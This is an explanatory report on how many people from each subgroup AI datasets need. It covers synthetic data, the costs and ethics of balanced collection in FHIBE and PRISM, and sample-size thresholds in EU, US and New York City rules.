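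The checks on artificial images have weaknesses too. In another experiment, the software check could treat up to 30% of the real photographs as unusual. The three small groups made up only 9% of the 756 photographs, so the check could reject artificial images for looking like real members of those groups. Human judges are also hard to replace with software. When people rejected 27 of 271 artificial images, the best of three automatic quality checks caught only about 6 of those 27.

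### What a generator can add

DALL·E 2 had trained on a huge number of other images, so it could produce faces unlike any in the small dataset. A generator trained only on the dataset lacks that outside information. If a subgroup contains ten real people, the generator can vary their records slightly, blend them, or fill in what is missing with patterns from the majority.

Those borrowed patterns may be wrong. Suppose 80% of men with a certain heart condition have chest pain, but only 40% of women do. A generator trained mostly on men's records might produce artificial records in which 60% of women have chest pain. Adding 980 of these to the records of 20 real women would produce a dataset in which almost 60% of the women have chest pain. A model trained on it would have many more examples of women but would learn their symptoms less accurately.

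Generators can also edit real images instead of inventing people. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tested software that alters chest X-rays to hide signs of a patient's age and sex. It compared six approaches, including edited images, balanced sampling and unaltered data, on 15 diagnoses. The six did not differ significantly in how much the AUC varied across subgroups (p = 0.32). For the worst-served subgroup, the better of the two editing methods did about as well as balanced sampling or unaltered data.

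Before relying on artificial people, a developer should therefore check whether they work better than repeating the data from real ones. The comparison needs a test on real people whose data was not used to build the generator. Otherwise, a generator that copies its training data could look better than it is.

### Artificial people in a test

Artificial records cannot by themselves make a test more informative about real people. Suppose a model detects 18 of the 20 true cases among older women, a sensitivity of 90% with an interval from about 70% to 97%. If a generator turns those 20 cases into 1,000 similar ones and the model detects 900 of them, the usual formula gives an interval from 88% to 92%. But the evidence still comes from 20 women, and if they were unusual, the artificial cases will be too. Kish's formula would still give an effective sample size of 1,000, because it assumes that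 records are independent.

A generator that uses information from outside the dataset does not solve this. Testing the model on generated images measures how well it works on those images, and checking whether the result holds for real people requires data from real people. A developer with enough real people to check this precisely could test the model on them directly.

Artificial images are more useful for finding faults in a model. A developer can darken the skin in a photograph, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the developer has found a possible weakness to check on real people.

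## How are balanced datasets of people collected, and at what cost?

To collect a balanced dataset, researchers decide how many people they want from each group and recruit until they reach those numbers. Recruiting from small groups usually costs the most per person because their members are harder to find.

### Deciding how many people to sample

In *stratified sampling*, a researcher divides the population into groups and draws people at random from each. This requires a list that shows who belongs to which group, such as a patient register. Researchers without a list usually set *quotas* and accept volunteers until each group is full. Quotas control how many people from a group take part, but not which ones. For example, women over 75 who answer an online advertisement probably use computers more than most women their age, and recruiting more of them the same way would not correct this.

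Jerzy Neyman's 1934 defence of disproportionate samples came with a formula for dividing a sample between strata, now called *Neyman allocation*:

n_g = n × W_g S_g / sum of (W_g S_g) over all groups

Here n is the total sample size, W_g is a group's population share, and S_g is the standard deviation of the answers within the group. This division gives the most precise estimate of the population average. Groups with more varied answers get more than their population share. If answers vary equally in all groups, the result is proportional representation.

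Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a city, and 50% of the minority and 80% of everyone else are satisfied with the local hospital. For a yes-or-no answer, S is √(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.5 for the minority and 0.4 for the majority. The minority's share of the sample is then 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 12%. With 1,000 people, four ways of dividing the sample give these margins of error:

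| Sample | Majority | Minority | Margin for the whole city | Margin for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional representation | 900 | 100 | 2.5 points | 9.8 points |
| Neyman allocation | 878 | 122 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Deliberate oversampling | 700 | 300 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Balance | 500 | 500 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Neyman allocation does little for the minority in this example because it is designed only to make the city's figure precise. A researcher who also wants to know about the minority has to oversample it. Interviewing 300 of its members instead of 100 makes their margin of error much smaller and hardly affects the city's. The plain average of that sample would be 71% satisfied, since the minority supplies 30% of the answers. Giving each majority member a weight of 0.9/0.7 and each minority member a weight of 0.1/0.3 corrects the average to 77%.

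Rolf and colleagues' formula for training data gave a 25% share to a minority that made up 10% of the population and varied as much as the majority. This is more than Neyman allocation would give, because the formula is designed to keep the average error across people low. Neyman allocation minimises the error of a single estimated average, to which the minority contributes only a tenth.

The formula can also account for recruitment costs by dividing each group's W_g S_g by the square root of its cost per person. Quadrupling a group's cost per person then halves its sample size relative to the others. This makes the overall average cheaper to estimate but leaves fewer people from the groups that are hardest to reach, so a researcher who cares about those groups should first set a minimum sample size for each.

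### Faces taken from the web

The first large attempts to balance face datasets did not recruit participants. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) has 108,501 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with similar numbers from seven racial groups. Paid workers guessed each person's race, gender and age from the picture.

In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020), a team that included creators of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, tried to fix the dataset's categories of people. They judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories potentially offensive. Only 158 of the rest described something visible in a picture ("basketball player", for example, but not "philanthropist"). For those, they proposed a tool that removes images until a category is balanced by gender, skin colour or age.

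IBM released *Diversity in Faces* in January 2019, partly in response to evidence that face software worked badly for some groups. The dataset covered about a million Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences. In March 2019 NBC News reported that people in the photographs did not know they had been included. Illinois residents later sued IBM under the state's biometric privacy law, and the company stopped distributing the dataset. The copyright holder, usually the photographer, grants a Creative Commons licence, so the licence does not show that the person in the picture agreed to its use.

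This left developers who wanted to test for bias with few acceptable datasets. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes some as falling into "ethics nihilism", where they do not check for bias at all because they have no responsible way to do it.

### Recruiting people for FHIBE

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and were paid. Of the 27 earlier datasets that the paper compares with FHIBE, only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

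Outside companies recruited the participants for FHIBE, who submitted up to ten photographs of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Annotators then marked faces, joints and clothing so that developers can test software for many tasks. Developers may use the dataset to test models and reduce bias, but not for ordinary training.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a plan to have roughly equal numbers in 50 groups, defined by five age bands, five regions of ancestry and two sets of pronouns. An even split would give each age band and each region 20%, but the actual mix was very different. The figures in the table come from the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, which counts a photograph of two people once for each person. The last column gives the number of people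 in one of the tests, face verification, which checks whether software can tell that two photographs show the same person.

| | Share of images | People in the face verification test |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 55% | 895 |
| 30 to 39 | 23% | 333 |
| 40 to 49 | 9% | 145 |
| 50 to 59 | 8% | 114 |
| 60 and over | 4% | 57 |
| African ancestry | 48% | 638 |
| Asian | 40% | 689 |
| European | 8% | 126 |
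| American | 7% | 114 |
| Oceanian | 1% | 11 |

The numbers by pronoun in FHIBE were close to equal. The darkest of six skin types accounted for 29% of the images and the lightest for 5%. Most older face datasets mostly show lighter-skinned people, so FHIBE fills a gap, but developers who need to test software on older Europeans will find few in it.

Rules about who could take part also shaped the dataset. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag do not explain the choice of states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington all have laws on biometric data. Participants also had to pass a short English test, because the consent forms and instructions were in English. Only 0.3% of the images came from low-income countries, compared with 71.5% from lower-middle-income ones. Because Sony excluded residents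 of mainland China, we can learn little about people in rural China from FHIBE, however many participants of Asian ancestry it includes.

### Where the images and the money went

Nearly two-thirds of the images that Sony collected did not reach the final dataset:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| Collected | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
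| Removed because the sender might not be the person pictured | 3,848 |
| Removed for other reasons | 1,814 |
| Kept | 10,318 |

The other reasons included small errors and random removal of images from groups that had more than they needed.

The suspicious images came from 1,718 people, and 2,017 people remained after that check. Staff then searched the web by hand for photographs of 400 of the remaining people and found 14 (3.5%). At that rate, a similar search for the other 1,617 would find about 57 more. An image can be online for innocent reasons, but some of these people may never have agreed to be in the dataset.

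Xiang and colleagues suspect that their effort to make the dataset fair and diverse encouraged fraud. The recruiting companies paid more for people in hard-to-find groups, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of them. The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Removing them made the dataset less balanced in age and ancestry, though keeping them would have made some of the balance false.

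The images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 for each one collected. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 for each image kept, or $383 per person. This excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, some of them part-time, over two to three years. GeoDE, a dataset of household objects, cost $1.08 per image, also excluding researchers' time.

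### What 40 people per group can measure

If FHIBE were split evenly among the 50 groups, each would have about 40 people and 206 images. If software worked for 36 of the 40 people in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be 77% to 96%. This interval is based on the number of people rather than images because images of the same person are not independent.

In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's program made no errors on one group of parliamentarians' portraits and erred on 21% of another. A test with 40 people in each group would detect a gap that large more than 80% of the time, but it would usually miss a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Tests that use graded scores, such as how closely a program's outline of a body matches the true outline, can require fewer people if the scores vary little from person to person.

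Many real groups are far below 40. Dividing people by age, pronouns, skin type and 20 smaller regions of ancestry produces 1,234 groups. The median group has nine images, probably from one or two people. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons, but a test on ten people can detect only very large failures.

ArcFace, a face verification program, recognised 72% of matching pairs of photographs of the 11 people of Oceanian ancestry, compared with 92% to 96% for the other ancestries. But the 72% rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across parts of the test. The program may work badly for people of Oceanian ancestry in general, or it may have had trouble with only two or three of these 11.

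A larger version with 385 people in each of the 50 groups, enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, would need 19,250 people. At FHIBE's average collection cost per person, collecting their data would cost about $3 million, before quality checks and legal work. The true cost would probably be higher, because most of the additional people would come from the groups that are hardest to recruit.

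### Biases found with FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues tested programs on eight image tasks. The programs most often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between programs. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on fairly light-skinned men of African ancestry, while another detector, MTCNN, did best on women with the same skin type and ancestry.

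The detailed labels were often more useful than the group averages, because they suggested causes:

- A program that divides faces into parts, such as eyes and mouth, scored 0.83 for people aged 18 to 29 and 0.79 for those of 60 and over. Much of the difference came from poor results on grey or white facial hair.
- Face verification worked less well for people who use "she". The oldest program tested, FaceNet, recognised 60% of their matching pairs and 82% of those of people who use "he", while a newer one, CurricularFace, recognised 97% and 99%. Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to greater variety in women's hairstyles.
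- RetinaFace found women's faces slightly more often than men's, partly because it had trouble with bald heads.

These explanations rest on correlations, so a developer should test them with edited photographs.

Even when groups have equal numbers of photographs, the photographs may not be comparable. Programs that find people in images did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. For one of these programs, the difference in FHIBE disappeared among photographs that showed most of the body. Programs also did unusually well on photographs from Angola, probably because the people stood closer to the camera and more of their bodies was visible.

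FHIBE may also make programs look better than they are. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the picture, and FHIBE's images are less varied than those in datasets collected from the web. One program for outlining people scored 0.93 to 0.95 on FHIBE but about 0.80 on COCO, a web dataset. A developer can use FHIBE to compare groups, but should measure overall accuracy on images like those the product will process.

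Xiang and colleagues also tested two general models that connect images with text. CLIP, from 2021, gave a gender-neutral description to 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. When asked what crime the person in a photograph had committed, BLIP-2, from 2023, often answered, and its answers were toxic more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. Both models are old, so these results are better evidence of what FHIBE can detect than of how current models behave.

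### Whose opinions train a chatbot?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so it matters who gives the ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, along with each person's background and views. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies.

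They used two kinds of sample. In the UK and the US, they asked for at least 300 people matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas meant to give each region of the world a similar number of people. The quotas could not overcome the shortage of English-speaking workers in some regions:

| Region of birth | People | Ethnicity | People |
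|---|---|---|---|
| US | 338 | White | 969 |
| Europe, without the UK | 313 | Black | 122 |
| UK | 292 | Hispanic | 122 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Asian | 95 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Mixed | 68 |
| Africa | 118 | Middle Eastern | 14 |
| Asia | 60 | Indigenous | 8 |

The table leaves out some smaller categories. Asia has more than half of the world's people but only 4% of PRISM's participants, fewer than half as many as Australia and New Zealand.

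Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people were too noisy to rank the top ten models reliably. By that standard, PRISM's 95 Asian participants are too few to show which models Asian people in general prefer, let alone people in any one Asian country.

They also simulated one group choosing a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from the US sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how much other participants liked it. When only White people chose, average satisfaction in the whole sample was higher than when a representative 100 chose, but lower among people who were not White.

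*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger study by Prolific's own staff, used oversampling. It had 23,404 people in the UK and the US compare pairs of 28 models. The study defined 22 overlapping strata, each combining country with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 belongs to three of them. It collected a similar number of comparisons from each stratum, between 1,848 and 2,636, and then weighted the results to match census data.

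Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Some of this variation is due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably.

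The statistical model cannot capture preferences specific to intersectional subgroups, because it adds together separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. For example, it could not represent older Black participants disliking a model that both older people and Black people in general liked. Petrova and colleagues also did not stratify by gender or education. As with PRISM, the results apply only to people who do paid online tasks.

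### Does targeted collection exploit people?

A company whose product works badly for a group may ask that group for the data to fix it. In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors for Google had sought out people with dark skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and given them $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Some contractors said managers had told them to hide the purpose. Google wanted to make a phone better at recognising dark-skinned faces, but the people least able to refuse bore the risk.

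Critics also warn of *hypervisibility*, in which companies and governments watch marginalised people more closely than other people. A dataset that represents their faces better can make this surveillance more accurate.

FHIBE addresses some of these objections. Participants knew the purpose and the risks, which included deepfakes. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. The terms of use forbid identifying the people in the images or using the images to test police software. Sony keeps the most sensitive details, such as disability and pregnancy, out of the public files.

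High pay is fairer than a gift card, but it can lead people in poor countries to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. The terms of use restrain only people who choose to follow them, and anyone with an email address can agree to the terms and download the images.

Participants can withdraw from FHIBE at any time and keep their pay. Sony then removes their images, tells users to delete the old version, and tries to find a similar replacement. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that withdrawal cannot affect software or publications that already draw on the data. Withdrawals also matter most in the smallest groups. If one of the 11 people of Oceanian ancestry left, the test would lose 9% of that group, and Sony would have few people to choose a replacement from. PRISM's participants had only 14 days to withdraw their data, and they earned £9 an hour.

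Even when people consent and are paid, the company or university makes the decisions. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participation in their project "remains thin", because people who give feedback do not usually share in the profits from the models they improve.

Some communities have kept control of their own data. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading aloud. Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people contributed some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software, and its licence requires that uses of the data benefit Māori. Trust probably helped recruitment, since contributors knew the organisation and shared its purpose. This approach works best when a community has an institution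 that can speak for it, which a subgroup such as "women over 60 with dark skin" lacks.

Developers can also reduce the burden by collecting less data. Xiang and colleagues suggest that if varied hairstyles cause a program's errors, developers could make it robust to hairstyles instead of collecting more faces from the group it fails. A test set usually needs far fewer people than a training set, and its creators can forbid other uses. But if developers collect nothing, members of the group may discover the failure themselves, at a border gate or in a hospital.

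## What do laws, regulators and statistical agencies count as enough?

Few laws specify how many people from each subgroup a dataset must include. The EU's AI Act requires data that represent the people concerned, but lets developers decide how much is enough. US guidance on medical software is similar. Rules that set a number usually have a narrower purpose, such as defining when an organisation may leave a small group out of its published results.

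### "Sufficiently representative"

The AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions and AI in many medical devices. *Article 10* (European Commission, official text as of 27 July 2026) requires training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The standard depends on the system's purpose, and the article gives no number.

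Developers must assess how much data they need, look for gaps, and work out how to address them. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. A combination of datasets can meet the standard, so a company with few older women in one dataset can add a second dataset that includes more of them.

None of this applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission can also limit the requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

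Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 with hardly any data on older applicants, and avoid Article 10 as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

The amendments kept the words "sufficiently representative", which European standards bodies are supposed to make more concrete. In June 2025 Davenport, the convenor of the responsible group, outlined two draft standards, one on data and one on bias (Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Davenport was still asking for help with the bias draft's section on measurement.

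### Using sensitive data to find bias

The 2026 amendments changed who may use sensitive data to check for bias. EU law gives special protection to data on race, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to age or sex. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a keeps that permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require these added groups to check for bias. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, so the permission already applies.

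The use must be strictly necessary. EU data protection bodies had asked for this limit in January 2026, as the National Law Review reports, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the final deal as reinstating it. Three of the conditions matter most for small subgroups:

- Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, cannot do the job.
- No other party may receive the sensitive data or have access to it.
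- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.

A developer can often meet the first condition, because artificial records cannot by themselves show how well a model works for real members of a small subgroup. The second condition is a bigger obstacle because it appears to stop hospitals from combining their records, which several may need to do to get enough patients from a small ethnic group. It also seems to prevent an outside body from holding the data and running the checks. The third condition means that a developer may have to collect the data again to test the next version of a model, which is most expensive for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

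Davenport's group was not writing a standard for the earlier version of this clause, partly because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

### Medical devices and health data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI medical devices in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The final version was still on the FDA's list of planned guidance in early 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency expects manufacturers to test a device's performance and safety "across representative populations" and to address bias early. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but they have good reason to follow it because the FDA decides which devices they may sell.

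The FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts have also agreed on ten principles for machine learning in medicine. Riley and colleagues consider sample size directly relevant to at least three of them. The principles call for adequate data but don't specify a number of patients.

In the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, Alderman and colleagues are more specific about subgroups. They advise developers to decide in advance which groups a system might serve badly, then report how well it works for each. The recommendations are voluntary and set no minimum group size.

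There is no required minimum sample size, but the lack of a duty to publish results for each subgroup may matter more. Most of the radiology studies that Walston and colleagues reviewed counted men and women but did not give separate results for them, and a minimum sample size would not have changed that.

### New York City's 2% rule

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The rules that define this audit took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

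The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate, the fraction of applicants it selects, for each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations. A category's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of Hispanic women and 50% of the most selected category, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8. The rules set no minimum ratio.

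Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) still requires the employer to publish the number of applicants in that category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the omission. Readers can therefore calculate the missing ratio themselves.

The table applies the rule to datasets of different sizes. The last column gives the margin of error for a selection rate of about 50%.

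| Applicants in the data | Applicants in the category | Share | Ratio required? | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 999 | Just under 2% | No | 3 points |
| 2,571 | 51 | Just under 2% | No | 13 |
| 500 | 15 | 3% | Yes | 23 |
| 168 | 4 | 2.4% | Yes | 35 |

The auditor may omit the ratio for a category of 999 people, where it would be quite precise, but must report it for a category of four, where it is almost meaningless. This happens because the rule is based on a category's share of the data, while precision depends mainly on the number of people in it.

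The totals of 2,571 and 168 come from DCWP's examples. In the larger one, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, the only one below 0.8 among the 14 combinations. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The 95% interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%. They are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could leave out their ratio, the lowest in the table.

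In the smaller example, the tool gives scores, and the auditor compares the fraction of each category that scores above the median. Two of the four Pacific Islander women score above it, for a ratio of 0.67. One more would have raised the ratio to 1.00. Tiny categories can also affect every other category's ratio. Three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If all four had scored above it, the ratio for White men would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.35, even though their own rate would not have changed.

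A group's share can also change when its size does not. Suppose 15 of an employer's 500 applicants are Native American. If the auditor adds 500 applicants from another employer, none of them Native American, the share falls from 3% to 1.5% and the ratio becomes optional. The rules allow auditors to combine data like this, and a company that sells hiring tools could choose which employers' data to provide.

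The calculations exclude applicants of unknown race or sex. The larger example has 250 of them, about six times the number of Native American applicants. Employers must publish the number excluded, but the rules do not limit it.

The rules also do not specify how much data is enough. An employer may use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the rules do not define that phrase. Statistical significance describes a measured difference rather than the amount of data, and even a large audit of a fair tool should usually find no significant difference.

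Enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, has been weak. The state comptroller found that the city handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns employers to expect closer scrutiny after the comptroller's audit.

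### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio comes from the US government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The employer can then defend the method by showing that it measures something the job requires.

Applying the four-fifths rule mechanically would often flag fair employers when a group is small and clear unfair ones when groups are large. Suppose an employer selects half of a large majority, and each member of a smaller group also has a 50% chance of selection. By luck alone, the smaller group's selection rate would fall below 80% of the majority's about 17% of the time with ten applicants in the smaller group, 10% with 30, and 2% with 100. But if an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the women's rate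 is 90% of the men's, which passes, although chance would almost never produce such a gap.

Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a ratio above 0.8 can count if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The official Q&A on the guidelines also advises against enforcement when hiring one different person would turn a group's disadvantage into an advantage.

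Under the guidelines, employers should check each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of their own workforce, whereas New York's 2% threshold applies to a group's share of applicants. If a group is 5% of the local labour force but only 1% of applicants, the guidelines still call for a check, but a New York auditor may omit the group's ratio because it is underrepresented among applicants.

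The federal rule may not last much longer. It was always guidance, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional, partly because they pressured employers to consider race (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind their interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, though other agencies could still apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review.

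The Civil Rights Act would still apply if the guidelines were rescinded. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act itself protects workers from AI tools that create unfair barriers. Burrows sees it as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for such tools.

New York's rule takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the form (EEOC, 2026). Seyfarth explains that the vote only began the process, so employers must still file. If the form is abolished, the city may have to write its own list of categories.

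### When a statistical agency withholds a number

The US National Center for Health Statistics runs large national health surveys and has to decide which results are reliable enough to publish. Its 2017 standards for percentages start with a minimum of 30 people but do not stop there:

1. Withhold the percentage if either the sample size or the effective sample size is below 30.
2. Calculate a 95% confidence interval. Withhold the percentage if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. If it is at most 5 points wide, the percentage can usually be published.
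3. For widths in between, withhold the percentage if the interval is more than 1.3 times as wide as the percentage itself is large.

Thirty people are often too few to pass. If 15 of 30 answer yes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 69%, which is too wide. With a simple random sample, passing requires almost 50 people if the result is 50%, about 100 if it is 10%, and just over 200 if it is 5%.

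The standard is more lenient for very rare outcomes. If 1 person in a sample of 110 has a disease, the interval runs from almost 0% to about 5%. This interval is narrow enough to pass the second step, although the true figure could be more than five times the published 0.9%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for showing that the disease is uncommon, but not for planning how many hospital beds to provide.

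Other thresholds protect privacy. In its online database of deaths, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides counts below ten for states and smaller areas, because such counts might identify someone. It also marks death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths as unreliable. A rate based on 15 deaths therefore meets the privacy threshold but is too imprecise to rely on.

Readers can sometimes work out a hidden small number from the published ones. Suppose a school reports that 150 of its 200 pupils passed a test and publishes results for every ethnic group except one. If the published groups add up to 196 pupils and 148 passes, the hidden group has four pupils, two of whom passed. Agencies often prevent this by hiding a second group's result as well, so a large group's result can go unpublished because another group is small.

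### Minimum group sizes in schools

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires US states to judge schools partly by the results of subgroups, including ethnic groups, pupils from poor families, pupils with disabilities and pupils learning English. Each state chooses how many pupils a subgroup needs before its results count. The number must be statistically sound, protect pupils' privacy and be the same for every subgroup. Most states have chosen a number between 10 and 30.

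A 2016 federal regulation would have required states to justify any minimum subgroup size above 30, but Congress repealed it in 2017. States still have to explain how they chose their minimum.

A high minimum can exclude many pupils. If a district has 20 schools with 25 English learners each, a minimum of 30 excludes all 500 from the schools' subgroup results, while a minimum of 10 includes them all. But results for small subgroups change a lot from year to year. In a group of ten, one more pupil failing lowers the pass rate by ten percentage points, compared with about three in a group of 30.

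A fixed minimum also gives schools an incentive to stay just below it. A school with 30 pupils with disabilities could avoid having those pupils' results count by classifying one fewer child as disabled, and that child might then lose support. Combining results from two or three years reduces both problems, since more subgroups reach the minimum and chance matters less, but recent improvements or declines take longer to show.

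### What the thresholds are for

A rule meant to ensure precision should depend on the number of people and the width of the confidence interval, as the health statistics standards do. A rule meant to protect privacy should also depend on the number of people, but its minimum can be much lower. A group of ten may be large enough to conceal one person's answer but far too small to measure a model's accuracy.

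Administrative burden is a weaker reason to omit a group. New York already requires auditors to count the applicants and calculate the selection rate even for omitted categories, so the impact ratio takes only one more division. Auditors may reasonably worry that readers will take a ratio based on 17 people too seriously, but publishing the ratio with its uncertainty interval would address that worry.

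None of these numbers shows that a dataset is suitable for training or testing a model. A hospital's data could include 30 older women, enough to pass the first step of the health statistics standards, but only three who are ill. New York's impact ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool could select equal fractions of two groups while choosing the best candidates from one and random candidates from the other.

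### Fixed minimums or justified ones

A fixed minimum is easy to understand, and people outside a company can check whether the company has met it. The company also cannot avoid it by choosing convenient assumptions. These advantages matter when a regulator has few statisticians. If New York struggled to review audits that mostly involve simple division, it would find it harder to judge hundreds of separate arguments about sample size.

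No single minimum suits every purpose. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 people with the disease. Finding them takes about 280 members of a subgroup if half have the disease, but about 13,900 if 1% do. A minimum of 300 would be enough in the first case, but in the second, 300 people would include only about 3 with the disease. Companies may also stop collecting data once they reach a legal minimum.

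A fixed minimum for training data could also waste money. Vethman and colleagues trained models on health data with different mixes of people, keeping the total number of people and the number of cases constant. Their results suggest that better representation of age groups could narrow performance gaps between them, while gaps by sex and education appeared unrelated to representation. A law that required equal numbers by age, sex and education would make developers pay to balance sex and education, which might not narrow those gaps.

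Justified, purpose-specific numbers avoid these problems but are easier to manipulate. A developer who accepts a margin of error of 10 percentage points instead of 5 needs only 35 people who are ill instead of 139. The developer could also lower the number required by assuming a higher sensitivity than the model has. Under the EU's "sufficiently representative" standard, a company might make such choices after seeing how much data it already has.

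Regulators could combine the two approaches. They could require every developer to publish counts, results and confidence intervals for each named subgroup above a low minimum size set to protect privacy. Any developer who claims that a system works for a subgroup would also have to state, before testing, the largest error or gap it considers acceptable, and show that the test included enough people to detect anything worse. Regulators could check the published counts quickly and spend the rest of their time on the claims where a mistake would do the most harm.
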